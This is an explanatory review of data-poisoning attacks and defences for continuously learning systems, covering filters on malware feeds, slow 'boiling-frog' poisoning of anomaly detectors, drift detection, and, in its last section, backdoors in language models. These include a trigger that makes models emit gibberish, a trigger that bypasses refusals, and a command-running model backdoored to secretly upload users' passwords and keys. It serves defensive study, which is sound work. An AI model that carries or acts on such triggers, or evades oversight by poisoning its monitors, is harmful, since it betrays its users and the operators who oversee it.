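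The hard task has 10,000 features. Each clean example has one feature equal to 1 or −1, and its sign gives the correct label. The other 9,999 features are 0. A clean example therefore gives information about only one weight, and only about one in 10,000 clean examples gives information about any particular weight.

However, the attacker can change many weights at once. After every ten clean examples, the attacker picks 1,000 weights that are not yet negative and sends an example that lowers all of them. The length limit allows each of the 1,000 features a value of 1/√1000, or about 0.03. The update lowers each weight by at least half of that, so the poisoned example lowers the sum of all the weights by at least 15.8. The ten clean examples before it raise the sum by at most about 5.2.

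The sum can't fall forever, because the attacker stops lowering a weight once it is negative. So for most of the stream, the attacker must have fewer than 1,000 of the 10,000 weights left to lower, because the rest are already negative. The model can then classify at most about a tenth of the clean examples correctly. Wang and colleagues prove that, with probability above 99%, the model gets at least half of the first million clean examples wrong.

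Both tasks have the same filter and the same share of poison. A malware detector is probably more like the hard task, since it may have thousands of features, and a typical program uses only a few of them.

### Tests on four data sets

Wang and colleagues then ran attacks on four real datasets: medical records for diagnosing breast cancer (9 features), IMDB film reviews (100), handwritten 1s and 7s (784), and pictures of bags and sandals (784). The filters were the length limit, the distance to the centroid and the slab score.

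In one set of tests, the attacker tried to reverse the model by adding poison to the end of the stream. For the digits, this meant 100 poisoned images after 8,000 clean ones. The length limit was the weakest defence. The slab filter was potentially the strongest because, according to the theory, reversal was impossible even at thresholds that kept 70% to 80% of the clean examples. The attack that Koh and colleagues designed for fixed data sets was ineffective here because it ignored the order of the examples.

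At some thresholds where the theory predicted an easy attack, the attacker ran out of poisoned examples before reaching the target. When the researchers raised the learning rate to 1, the attacker succeeded at these thresholds but still failed where the theory predicted that reversal was impossible. Relying on a filter that only slows an attack is therefore risky, because a change to the training settings can remove the protection.

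In the other set of tests, the attacker supplied 10% of the stream at randomly chosen positions and could see the current model. The streams were 400 examples long for breast cancer and 1,000 for the other three data sets. The slab filter was the most effective on all four data sets, and the length limit was the least effective. The centroid filter did better than the length limit on every data set except the film reviews.

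Task difficulty mattered here, as it had in the artificial examples. The breast cancer model made the fewest errors, because clean records quickly corrected it. The film review model made the most, and with a weak filter the attacker caused more errors than there were poisoned reviews. The slab filter still kept the error low when the researchers raised the share of poison to 20%.

They also tested filter thresholds that kept 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% of the clean examples. Keeping 70% or 90% usually gave the lowest error. Looser thresholds admitted more damaging poison, while stricter ones removed so many clean examples that the model learned too slowly. In the two artificial tasks above, a length limit below 1 would discard every clean example, so the model would learn only from poison.

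The security company receives 560,000 clean files a night, so a filter that keeps 90% of them discards 56,000, and one that keeps 70% discards 168,000. The company could normally use a loose threshold and tighten it when an account behaves suspiciously or a release test fails, but by then it would have admitted some poison.

Wang and colleagues tested only linear models. They calculated the centroids from a clean reference set of 100 medical records, 1,000 images or 5,000 reviews, drawn from the same collection as the stream, so they did not test the filter under concept drift. The attackers tried to cause general errors, and the researchers left neural networks, targeted attacks and backdoors for later work.

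### A filter on a malware feed

Dolejš and colleagues' experiment from May 2026 is the closest to the running example. Their detector is a nonlinear ensemble of decision trees, and their poison consists of real Windows programs. They altered malicious files without changing what the files do. One method adds entries to the import table, the list of outside functions a program uses, and another adds whole sections copied from benign software. The attacker doesn't have the company's detector and instead tests the altered files on a substitute trained on public data.

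The researchers added the altered files to the training set with the label "benign", retrained the detector and tested it on separate files. Recall is the share of malicious files that the detector catches. ROC AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random malicious file a higher score than a random benign one.

| Additions to each file | Poison in training set | Recall | False-positive rate | Decision threshold | ROC AUC |
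|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 94.7% | 3.2% | 0.597 | 0.9922 |
| 2 import entries | 2.85% | 86.0% | 0.9% | 0.794 | 0.9918 |
| 8 import entries, 8 sections | 6.73% | 93.1% | 2.0% | 0.700 | 0.9922 |

The smallest alteration did by far the most damage, despite using less than half as much poison. Dolejš and colleagues suggest this is because lightly altered files lie closer to the detector's boundary. Performance stayed stable when the altered files had correct labels, so the false labels caused the harm.

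However, the fall in recall may exaggerate the damage. The ROC AUC hardly changed, so the poisoned detector still ranked malicious files above benign ones almost as well as before. The decision threshold, the score above which the detector calls a file malicious, rose from 0.597 to 0.794, so the detector missed more malware but also raised fewer false alarms. The threshold probably rose because the researchers aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.5%. A malicious file labelled "benign" counts as a false alarm when the detector flags it, so poison in the data used to set the threshold pushes the threshold up.

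If that is the explanation, the company could recover part of the lost recall by setting the threshold on a clean reference set, which would not work if the poison had damaged the ranking itself. In either case, until someone corrects the threshold, the detector customers are using misses 14% of malware instead of 5%.

The defence was a group of three models trained on separate data. One used the distribution of bytes in a file, another its content (such as text strings and library names), and the third its structure. A file entered the training set automatically only if all three models agreed, and otherwise went to an analyst. Together, the models stopped 95.6% of the poisoned files and let through 84.5% of the clean ones. The structural model alone stopped 94.2% of the poisoned files, compared with 25.0% for the byte model and 18.4% for the content model.

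The 95.6% applies to the most heavily altered files, each with eight import entries and eight sections added. These files did not do the most damage. The structural model may also detect lightly altered files well, since Dolejš and colleagues describe changes to the import table as highly detectable, but the 95.6% doesn't measure this. They measured the damage and the filtering separately, so the result doesn't show how much recall a detector trained on the filtered files would have regained.

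Suppose 6.7% of the files in a nightly batch were heavily altered poison. At the rates above, the filter would reduce that share to about 0.4%. That might be low enough to prevent a general loss of accuracy, but not a targeted attack like the one by Lan and colleagues. The filter would also send the analysts more than 80,000 clean files, more than they could check in a night, so the company would have to leave most of these files out of training.

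The experiment used 12,500 files and a single round of poisoning. In a real feed, the attacker could try again every night, see which files the detector had learned to accept, and adjust the next batch. Dolejš and colleagues list repeated poisoning as future work.

### Tests with adaptive attackers since 2025

Few researchers have tested filters on streams since 2019. In March 2025, the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* still listed poisoning of online and continual learning, including attacks that introduce poison gradually over many learning cycles, as a direction for future research.

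*Online AutoML* (2026) tests adversarial training instead of outlier filtering, using models that learn continuously from the network traffic of small connected devices. In adversarial training, the operator trains the model on manipulated examples so that it learns to cope with them. The attacks reverse labels or add random noise. At the highest level of poisoning, the best models reached F1 scores (out of 100) of 90.4 against reversed labels and 93.3 against noise. These attacks follow a fixed procedure, so the scores show little about how the defence would perform against an attacker who watches the model and responds.

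*WAPP* (2026) combines filtering with the kind of trust decision that zero trust requires. It studies website firewalls that learn from live traffic which requests to allow. An attacker who sends enough malicious requests during learning may get them added to the list of permitted requests. The researchers measure when this makes learning unsafe, then filter out requests from untrusted sources before the firewall learns its rules.

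The most thorough recent work on adaptive attackers, *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025), gives a proof instead of testing a list of attacks. It builds on *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), which calculated approximate upper limits on the damage to a learner that removes outliers from a fixed data set and then trains. The 2025 paper extends this idea to a stream of data. Its attacker sees every version of the model and chooses each poisoned example accordingly. Each new example is poisoned with probability ε, and the attacker must choose the poisoned examples from an allowed set, which can represent the examples a filter would accept.

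The proof gives every possible model w a number λ(w). Suppose that, for every model and every poisoned example the attacker might choose,

loss(w) + expected λ(new w) − λ(w) ≤ B.

When this inequality is summed over a long stream, the λ of each new model cancels against the λ of the same model at the next step, so only the first and last remain. Dividing by the length of the stream makes these two terms negligible, so the average loss is at most B. This holds for every strategy, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Finding a function λ that makes B small is difficult, but Bose and colleagues show how to do it efficiently for some simple learners.

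One of these learners estimates an average, and a filter limits how far an attacker can shift it. Suppose the company keeps a running average of how many files benign programs open, and moves it slightly towards each new value. If 5% of the values are poisoned and the filter accepts only values within 8 of the true average, the attacker can shift the estimate by at most 5% of 8, or 0.4, in expectation, whereas without the filter there would be no limit.

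For classification, Bose and colleagues limited the length of the examples and added a term to the update rule that shrinks all the weights a little at every step. They calculated a guaranteed maximum for the damage to linear image classifiers when 1% to 5% of the data was poisoned. They then ran three kinds of attack, two of which used the model's current parameters to design each example, and all three did less damage than that maximum. They also tested a linear model that learns from human ratings how helpful a language model's answers are. This model was vulnerable, both in theory and under attack, when the learning rate and shrinkage were poorly chosen.

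These guarantees rely on the length limit that Wang and colleagues found weak. The two results are compatible because they concern different attackers. An attacker who can put all the poison together at the end of the stream can steer the model wherever they like. If at most one example in twenty is poisoned on average, clean examples keep pulling the model back, and the shrinking weights gradually erase what it learned from the poison. An operator can get closer to these conditions by limiting each source's share of the stream and mixing the sources before training, so that no attacker can supply a long run of examples.

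## Can an attacker poison slowly enough to pass as ordinary change?

If an operator computes a filter's centroids once, from clean data, an attacker can't change what the filter counts as normal, but the filter gradually goes out of date. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) cites a study of an industrial test plant where a detector trained on older data was useless on newer data until the researchers retrained it.

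A detector has to update as the world changes, or it will raise more and more false alarms. But it updates by learning from the data it accepts, so an attacker can train it to accept an attack. The attacker sends data just inside the detector's limits, waits for the detector to update, and then sends data just inside the new limits. This is slow poisoning, which researchers also call a boiling-frog attack, after the folk tale that you can boil a frog by heating the water gradually.

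Suppose the security company rejects any file labelled "benign" that is more than a set distance from the benign centroid, and moves the centroid each time it accepts a file. A typical ransomware program with a false label is far outside the limit at first. The attacker wants to move the centroid towards the ransomware until the filter accepts it.

### How far one accepted file moves the centre

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how many examples this takes. Their detector has a centre c and a fixed radius r, and accepts an example x if ‖x − c‖ ≤ r. In the simplest version, each accepted example then moves the centre by 1/n of the distance between them:

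new c = c + (x − c) / n.

The detector learns from a window of n examples at any time. Rejected examples have no effect, so the attacker does best with an example exactly on the boundary, on the straight line from the centre to the target. This example is a distance r from the centre, so it moves the centre by r/n. The boundary moves too, so the next poisoned example can lie r/n further out. After i poisoned examples, the centre has moved by ir/n.

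If the ransomware is 4 radii from the centre, the filter accepts it once the centre has moved 3 radii. With a window of 1,000 examples, that takes 3,000 poisoned files.

The attack is much harder if the detector keeps all its past data. The first poisoned example is then one of n + 1, the second is one of n + 2, and so on, so each moves the centre less than the one before. Adding up these steps gives a total shift of at most

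r ln(1 + i/n).

Moving the centre 3 radii now takes at least n(e³ − 1) examples, or about 19,100. The number grows exponentially with distance, so a target 5 radii away would take about 147,000 examples, compared with 5,000 for the fixed window.

If a detector keeps all its data, new honest data lose influence over time, just as poisoned data do. After several years, data reflecting a real change in benign software would have to outweigh all the earlier data before the detector's centre caught up. As Kloft and Laskov point out, this defeats the purpose of updating the detector. A larger fixed window is a compromise, because it slows the attacker and the detector's adaptation to honest change by the same factor.

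They also studied which old example the detector should drop when a new one arrives. Dropping the oldest or a random one gives the attacker roughly the same steady progress. In simulations with 100 starting examples, the attacker still advanced steadily when the detector dropped the example most similar to the new one, a rule that looks safer because it keeps the remaining data varied. The advance was slow with 2 features, but with 100 features it was faster than against the simplest version.

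The radius is fixed in all of these calculations. In the journal version of the paper, Kloft and Laskov (2012) explain that operators usually set it by hand after looking at false alarms. If the detector also learned the radius from the data, an attacker could poison that too.

### How honest data pull the centre back

So far, the attacker has supplied all the new data. Usually honest examples arrive as well, and they pull the centre back towards where it started. Suppose a share v of the stream is poisoned and the centre has already moved D radii. A poisoned example moves it forward by 1/n of a radius. An honest example moves it back by D/n on average, because honest examples are still centred on the old position. The two effects balance when

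v × 1 = (1 − v) × D, so D = v / (1 − v).

This is the furthest the attacker can expect to move the centre, however long the attack lasts. With 10% of the stream, the limit is 0.11 radii. Kloft and Laskov also calculated how quickly the centre gets there. The expected shift after i examples, honest and poisoned together, is

[1 − (1 − (1 − v)/n)ⁱ] × v / (1 − v).

When 10% of the examples are poisoned and the window is 1,000 examples, the centre has moved 0.066 radii after 1,000 examples and 0.110 after 5,000. A larger window would slow this shift but would not reduce how far the centre eventually moves.

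The next table shows the effort an attacker needs for several distances. The middle columns assume that no honest data arrive during the attack. The last column shows the share of the data an attacker must supply when honest data do arrive and the window is fixed.

| Shift needed (radii) | Poisoned examples, window of 1,000 | Poisoned examples, all data kept | Share of stream needed |
|---|---|---|---|
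| 0.1 | 100 | 105 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 649 | 33% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,718 | 50% |
| 3 | 3,000 | 19,086 | 75% |

How far an attacker can move a centre depends on their share of the data that update it. A partner who sends 2,000 of the security company's 560,000 nightly files could move the benign centre by at most 0.004 radii. If the company kept a separate centre for printer drivers and received 3,000 honest ones a night, the partner's 2,000 files would make up 40% of that centre's data, and the limit would rise to 0.67 radii.

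The theorem assumes that the detector starts from clean data and that poisoned and honest examples arrive in random order, with each new example poisoned with probability v. The limit therefore does not cover an attacker who sends thousands of examples in an unbroken run. It applies only to the average shift, although the variation around that average becomes negligible when the window is large.

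The most important assumption is that honest data do not drift. If honest data moved 0.5 radii towards the attacker's target, the same balance would put the centre 0.5 + v/(1 − v) radii from its starting point. An attacker could therefore wait for ordinary change to move the centre most of the distance, then use poisoned data to move it the rest of the way.

### Limiting the false-alarm rate

The calculation also assumes that the detector accepts every honest example, even after the centre has moved. In reality, some honest examples on the far side fall outside the boundary and are rejected. They no longer pull the centre back, and the attacker's share of the accepted data grows. If the centre moved more than 2 radii, the detector would reject all honest data and learn only from poison.

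Kloft and Laskov therefore add a second safeguard, which limits the share of honest data that the detector may flag. If the false-positive rate exceeds a limit α, the operator restores a safe version and temporarily switches off updating. The limit on the expected shift becomes

[v + α(1 − v)] / [(1 − v)(1 − α)].

With 10% poison and an α of 0.5%, this comes to 0.117 radii, only slightly more than before. This version of the theorem also assumes that honest data are spread symmetrically around their average.

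The operator can hold new training data back, for example for 24 hours, to measure the false-positive rate reliably, and train on the data only if the rate is acceptable. But ordinary drift also raises the rate, so this safeguard could stop updates just when the detector needs to adapt.

### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their results on 2,950 ordinary requests to a web server at a German research institute and on attacks of 20 exploit types from Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit. The detector counted the three-byte sequences in each request. An attacker can hide poison in such traffic fairly easily, because some types of web request may include extra content that the server is supposed to ignore.

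In the first test, the attacker controlled all the new data and the detector had a window of 250 requests. No exploit required the attacker to replace more than 35% of the window, or about 88 requests. The poisoned requests moved the centre at about half the theoretical speed for the simplest detector, probably because real requests could only approximate the ideal poison.

The attack needed so few requests because the exploits were close to normal traffic. In a second test, with 1,000 training requests, the exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary. By the formula above, the attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. Kloft and Laskov tested this by simulating the attack for one of the hardest exploits, for which the formula gives 15.2%. The attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

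Generating 15% of all traffic could be very expensive on a busy website. It would be much easier on a site with few visitors, or at night if the detector updates around the clock.

They also looked for a practical limit on false alarms. The detector normally flagged 0.1% of honest requests. After simulating attacks of 10,000 steps with different shares of poison, they recommended a limit of 0.5%, so that weak attacks would not keep interrupting the administrator. This suited their data, but an operator whose traffic changes more would need a higher limit and get a weaker guarantee.

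### Poisoning a network's traffic monitor

An attacker can change which patterns a detector treats as normal even if the detector measures reconstruction error and has no single centre to drag. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) showed this in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, using data from Abilene, a US research network. Their detector used principal component analysis to find the four main directions in which traffic on the network's links varied, and the operator retrained it every week.

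The attacker wanted to overwhelm a victim's computer by sending a flood of traffic through the network. To prepare, the attacker spent a week sending useless extra traffic, called chaff, along the same route. The chaff varied a lot, so the detector learned that large variations on that route were normal.

A network with two links shows why this works. Suppose traffic on the first link has a variance of 100, traffic on the second has a variance of 25, and the two are unrelated. A detector that keeps only one direction will keep the first link, so a flood on the second counts entirely as error. If chaff raises the second link's variance to 121, the detector will keep the second link instead, and a flood there will produce no error.

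The most effective method added chaff only when traffic was already above average, and added more the higher it was. This raised variance a lot while adding little total traffic. The detector missed 4% of floods on clean data, twice as many when chaff raised average traffic along the route by 4%, and 24% when chaff raised it by 10%. Keeping more than four directions did not solve the problem.

Slow poisoning was even more effective. The attacker increased the volume by 5% a week for three weeks, and each week's detector learned from traffic that the previous, already poisoned detector had accepted. By the end, a flood had a 50% chance of getting through. If the increases compounded, traffic in the third week was only about 16% higher than at the start, which an operator could easily mistake for ordinary growth.

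In *ANTIDOTE* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues studied attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The weakest adds chaff at random, a better-informed one can see the current traffic on one link, and the strongest knows all present and future traffic and can add chaff anywhere. The researchers considered the strongest attacker unrealistic and included it to find the limits of the method. They also found that slow poisoning took longer than the one-week attacks but could raise the share of missed floods just as high with far less chaff.

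Other researchers found a similar weakness in software that estimates delays between computers on the internet. Two groups had proposed outlier filters to protect these systems from false measurements. In *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (2012, first presented in 2009), Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues got past this kind of defence with gradual changes and caused more disruption than the earlier attacks. They concluded that outlier detection alone could not secure such systems.

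### A detector based on medians

Rubinstein and colleagues' defence, also called ANTIDOTE, replaces variance with a measure that extreme values affect much less. The median absolute deviation is

MAD = median of |xᵢ − median(x)|.

Five traffic measurements of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 have a standard deviation of 1.4 and a MAD of 1. If an attacker changes the 14 to 100, the standard deviation rises to 35.4, but the MAD is still 1. The new detector selects the directions in which traffic has the largest MAD, so a limited amount of chaff has little influence on the selection.

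The researchers also changed the alarm threshold. The original detector's threshold was set for normally distributed errors, but large errors were more common than they would be under a normal distribution. The new threshold uses the Laplace distribution, which allows for more large errors.

ANTIDOTE performed about as well as the original detector when nobody was poisoning the data, and far better under attack. It rejected more of the poisoned training data, missed fewer floods and protected almost every route through the network. With moderate amounts of chaff, the original detector performed nearly as poorly as random guessing.

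A median resists extreme values only while they are a minority, so an attacker who can alter more than half of the measurements can move it anywhere. It can also slow adaptation to legitimate change. If a new service causes large variations in traffic for two hours a day, a detector based on medians may keep treating that traffic as abnormal, because most measurements have not changed.

### Autoencoders in industrial plants

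Later research tested whether neural networks were harder to poison. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) studied autoencoders that monitor industrial plants by learning how the sensors, pumps and valves normally behave together. The attacker controls a sensor and wants it to report a false value, for example that a full water tank is nearly empty, so that the plant keeps pumping until the tank overflows. The autoencoder would usually flag the false reading.

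Kravchik and Shabtai tested poisoning against an autoencoder used as an anomaly detector, with recordings from a small water treatment plant at a university in Singapore. In their setup, the operator regularly retrains the autoencoder using only data that raised no alarm. The attacker knows everything about the detector, but the plant's controller and the detector receive the same false readings. The autoencoder resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in the data, and Kravchik and Shabtai suggested that detectors of this kind might be more robust than those for malware or images.

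The follow-up by Kravchik and colleagues gave a less reassuring result. It used seven attacks on the plant's water-level sensors and two methods of generating poison. The simpler method starts with a normal recording and moves it towards the false recording that the attacker eventually wants to use:

next recording = current recording + s × (target − current recording) / 2.

The factor s starts at 1. If the new recording would raise an alarm, the attacker reduces s and tries again. Otherwise the recording enters the training data, the detector learns from it, and the attacker takes the next step from there. The second method, which calculates how each change to the poison would affect the trained network, did better on artificial signals but not on the plant data.

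When the autoencoder examined two time steps at once, the simpler method succeeded for all seven attacks, using 1 to 11 poisoned recordings. When the autoencoder examined 30 time steps, the method succeeded for six of the seven, using 5 to 39 recordings. The two papers used closely related methods and data from the same plant, so the resistance found in 2020 probably depended on the details of the test rather than on a general property of autoencoders.

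In the second paper's tests on artificial signals, however, the attacker often needed several times as much poison as there was original training data. Injecting that much in a real plant could take long enough for someone to notice or for natural changes to undo the work. The network's design also limited the values it could output, so some attacks were impossible even with unlimited time. Generating each piece of poison took about 30 to 90 seconds, too slow for an attack in real time. The experiments used recordings, and nobody has tried the method on the running plant.

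Kravchik and colleagues tested three defences:

- **A lower alarm threshold.** This forced the attacker to take smaller steps and made some attacks impossible. On the plant data, the threshold could fall from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms. But the data cover only 11 days, so they do not show how many false alarms a threshold of 0.05 would cause over a year of seasonal change and wear.
- **Longer sequences.** Examining 10 to 40 time steps instead of one usually made poisoning harder. It reduced the F1 score for detecting attacks slightly, from 84.6 to between 82.4 and 83.1.
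- **Two detectors.** One examined 2 time steps and the other 22, and either could raise an alarm. On an artificial signal, the attacker needed 8 poisoned samples to defeat the first detector alone, 5 to defeat the second and 62 to defeat both together.

### Does gradual change mean drift?

The NSA's 2025 guidance on AI data gives operators a rule for telling drift from poisoning. Slow changes in the data or the model's performance are more likely to come from drift, while abrupt and dramatic changes are more likely to come from an attack. This is because, according to the guidance, attackers often want to manipulate a model quickly and significantly.

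There are clear exceptions to both parts of the rule:

| | Harmless change | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | A network's traffic grows as it gains users | Chaff increases by 5% a week |
| Abrupt | A data supplier switches from miles to kilometres | Spammers send messages containing a whole dictionary |

The guidance's examples of drift include a switch from miles to kilometres, which would probably happen overnight, and a company merger, which can suddenly change how employees access data.

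The rule may still be right about what is most common. Suppose an operator sees 200 gradual and 20 abrupt harmless changes a year, plus two attacks. If both attacks are abrupt, they make up 2 of the 22 abrupt changes, or 9%, and none of the gradual ones. An abrupt change then deserves more attention than a gradual one, though it is still probably harmless. But attackers can also read the guidance, and if both switch to slow poisoning, every abrupt change is harmless and the two attacks are among 202 gradual changes.

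An attacker can choose how fast a change happens, so its speed is weak evidence of its cause. The rule is also risky because the usual response to drift, which the guidance recommends, is to update models regularly with current data. If an operator mistakes slow poisoning for drift and retrains on the latest data, the model learns from more of the attacker's data.

In the plant experiments, slow changes were also the easiest to hide. Two of the seven attacks changed a reported water level by a millimetre a second, and the others changed it abruptly. At the detector's default threshold, the attacker needed only one or two poisoned recordings to hide either gradual attack, because both attacks already looked nearly normal.

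### Comparing sources with one another

An operator can check whose data are changing rather than how fast. When developers adopt a new programming tool, files from many unrelated partners should begin to change. If only one partner's files are starting to resemble ransomware, poisoning is a more plausible explanation.

Kloft and Laskov's model shows how much this could help, although they did not test it. An attacker who controls 10% of the stream moves the centre 0.11 radii by sending files that lie one radius from it. Those files are then 1.11 radii from the honest average, so their source stands out clearly even though the overall centre has barely moved.

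Suppose the company holds back data from any source whose average is more than b radii from the average of the others. To avoid this, the attacker has to keep the average of the poisoned files within b. In the long run, the centre is the weighted average of honest and poisoned data, so it can move by at most about

v × b.

If the attacker controls 10% of the stream and b is 0.2, the shift is 0.02 radii instead of 0.11. All the exploits in the web experiment needed a larger shift.

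The comparison works only if the sources are independent, and an attacker may control several of them, for example through fake accounts. Kravchik and colleagues similarly argue that extra sensors in a factory protect against faults but may not stop an attacker. Sensors in one place usually share physical protection and often a supplier, so an attacker who can reach one can probably reach them all.

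This method also delays adaptation to genuine changes that begin with one source. The first partner to meet a new kind of malware will look different from the others, and so will a new partner that makes an unusual type of software. The company could send these files to an analyst instead of discarding them, but the review would delay the detector's learning from them. If a source sends only ten files a night, its average may also vary too much by chance for the comparison to be useful.

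### Measuring the total change

Slow poisoning works against checks that compare each update only with the last one. If a network operator investigates when traffic rises by more than 10% in a week, growth of 5% a week never triggers the check. If the operator instead compares traffic with a fixed, clean reference set from before the attack, the same growth passes the 10% limit in the second week, when traffic is 10.25% above the reference.

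The drawback is that legitimate changes add up too. Traffic that grows by 0.5% a week would exceed the limit in the 20th week. The operator then has to decide whether the growth is genuine and, if so, collect a new reference set. If the new set comes straight from the recent stream, it may include the poison it is supposed to reveal. At five minutes per file, an analyst would need more than 80 hours to check a new set of 1,000.

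The operator could also let the detector adapt within a limit around the clean reference. For example, the company might let the benign centre move up to half a radius from its original position and require an analyst's approval for anything further. The ransomware 4 radii away would then stay outside the filter unless an analyst approved a larger move. An exploit 0.1 radii outside the boundary could still get in, so the limit has to be smaller than the distance to the nearest attack that matters. A limit that small may leave very little room for legitimate drift.

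### Waiting before learning

The company could also hold back new files until their labels stop changing. The delay would give partners time to report a stolen password and give the company time to compare sources.

A delay does not change the limit of v/(1 − v). If nobody finds the poison during the delay, it has the same effect two weeks later. Delay is therefore useful only with another check that improves over time.

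The delay causes more false alarms when benign files change quickly. If they move by 0.01 radii a day, a 14-day delay leaves the centre 0.14 radii further behind, and more harmless files will fall outside the boundary. An operator could use a short delay for established partners and a longer one for anonymous uploads, though an attacker who stole an established partner's account would get the short delay too.

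### Drift detectors that expect an attacker

Many systems use a drift detector to decide when to retrain. A common type compares recent data with older data and signals drift when a statistical test finds a large enough difference. These tests were not designed to resist an attacker. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) shows that several commonly used methods can miss drift completely if someone arranges the data stream to avoid detection. It gives the exact conditions under which such streams exist and a method for constructing them.

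An attacker could exploit a drift detector in two ways. If the detector misses drift, the model can become less accurate without triggering retraining. If it flags poison as drift, the operator can end up retraining on bad data. Making the detector more sensitive helps with the first problem but worsens the second.

Korycki and Krawczyk (2023), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection Under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, designed a drift detector to handle both poisoning and natural change, using a restricted Boltzmann machine, a neural network that learns which combinations of values are common in its data. They divided adversarial drift into two types and introduced a measure, Relative Loss of Robustness, for comparing how drift detectors perform under poisoning. In experiments, their detector was robust on fully labelled streams and on streams with few labels. The second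 result is useful for malware, since nobody can label every file by hand. But robustness to the attacks tested does not guarantee robustness to an adaptive attacker who knows the detector and poisons the stream too slowly for it to detect.

Other researchers handle drift and attacks in a single system. Lara-Gutierrez, Fernandez-Gago and Onieva (2025), in *A Framework for Drift Detection and Adaptation*, argue that both make incoming data differ from the data the system learned from. Their system combines drift detection, retraining and filtering of harmful examples, and achieved an F1 score above 99 on a public network traffic data set. Other studies had found wrong labels and duplicate records in that data set, which can inflate results, although the researchers corrected some of these errors.

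A system should learn from drifted data and reject poisoned data, but the two are hard to tell apart because drift and attacks have the same effect. Lara-Gutierrez and colleagues warn that Reject On Negative Impact, which removes examples that make a model worse on trusted data, can also remove rare but important examples and leave the model less able to adapt. They therefore apply it only to examples that a clustering method has already marked as possible outliers, which saves computation and keeps more of the unusual but genuine data. This could also help a slow attacker, whose examples stay close to data the system has already accepted and so may never be marked for testing.

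## Can filters find backdoors in neural networks and language models?

Slow poisoning has to shift an average or a variance before the attack works, and the operator can measure that shift. A backdoor needs a much smaller change, because the model only has to connect a trigger with an answer.

Suppose someone writes several hundred harmless programs that all contain the same short string and submits them to the security company, which correctly labels them "benign". Although every file is authentic, the detector may learn that the string is a sign of harmless software. The attacker can then add the string to malware.

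A backdoor doesn't lower accuracy on ordinary files, so the release tests and Reject On Negative Impact don't detect it. Filtering is harder still for language models because they learn mostly from unlabelled text, which has no class centroids to measure distances from.

### The 250-document study

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web, and then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain share of the pretraining text to poison a model. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

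*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that this was wrong for simple backdoors. The study was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The largest was trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random positions. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text, and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

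Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, which Anthropic gives as the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and 400 to 900 tokens of random gibberish. This was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 was enough to make the text noticeably worse.

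The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size tested with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

Souly and colleagues then tried a different backdoor, which made an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. They varied the share of poison between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many into the same update made each less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

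The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

### Why a fixed number is a problem for filters

Several of the defences in earlier sections limit an attacker's share of the data. A 5% cap on anonymous uploads would not stop an attacker who needs only 0.00016% of the data. A filter that raises an alarm only when suspicious material exceeds some share of the stream would miss the attack too.

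Finding the poisoned documents one by one is also difficult. If the average document had 1,000 tokens, the largest model's training text would contain 260 million documents, and about one in a million would be poisoned. Even a filter that caught all 250 with a false-positive rate of 1% would flag about 10,000 clean documents for every poisoned one.

An operator could discard everything the filter flags, but this would prevent a backdoor only if the filter caught nearly all the poison. If 100 poisoned documents are too few to create a backdoor and an attacker submits 1,000, the filter must stop 90% of them. If the attacker submits 10,000, it must stop 99%.

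Anthropic argues that poisoning still somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the poison first and the defender can then inspect the data and the trained model. Attackers may also find it harder to get any document into a particular training set than to write 250 of them. Both arguments are weaker for a continuously learning system with an open channel, where the attacker can try again after every update.

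The study trained each model only once, so it did not test continuous updating directly. However, the largest model still learned the backdoor despite training on about a billion tokens of clean text, on average, between poisoned documents. An attacker who adds a few documents a week might therefore succeed eventually. This depends largely on how quickly the model forgets between poisoned documents, which could differ in a deployed model with other training settings.

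### More harmful behaviour

Souly and colleagues left open whether backdoors that cause more dangerous behaviour than gibberish would need more poisoned data. Experiments in 2026 suggest that they often do.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a backdoor into a 4-billion-parameter model that runs commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the model secretly upload the user's passwords and keys when the system date was in 2026. Across 161 training runs that varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these were nearly half of the data. It became common from about 1,000. As in the earlier study, the backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

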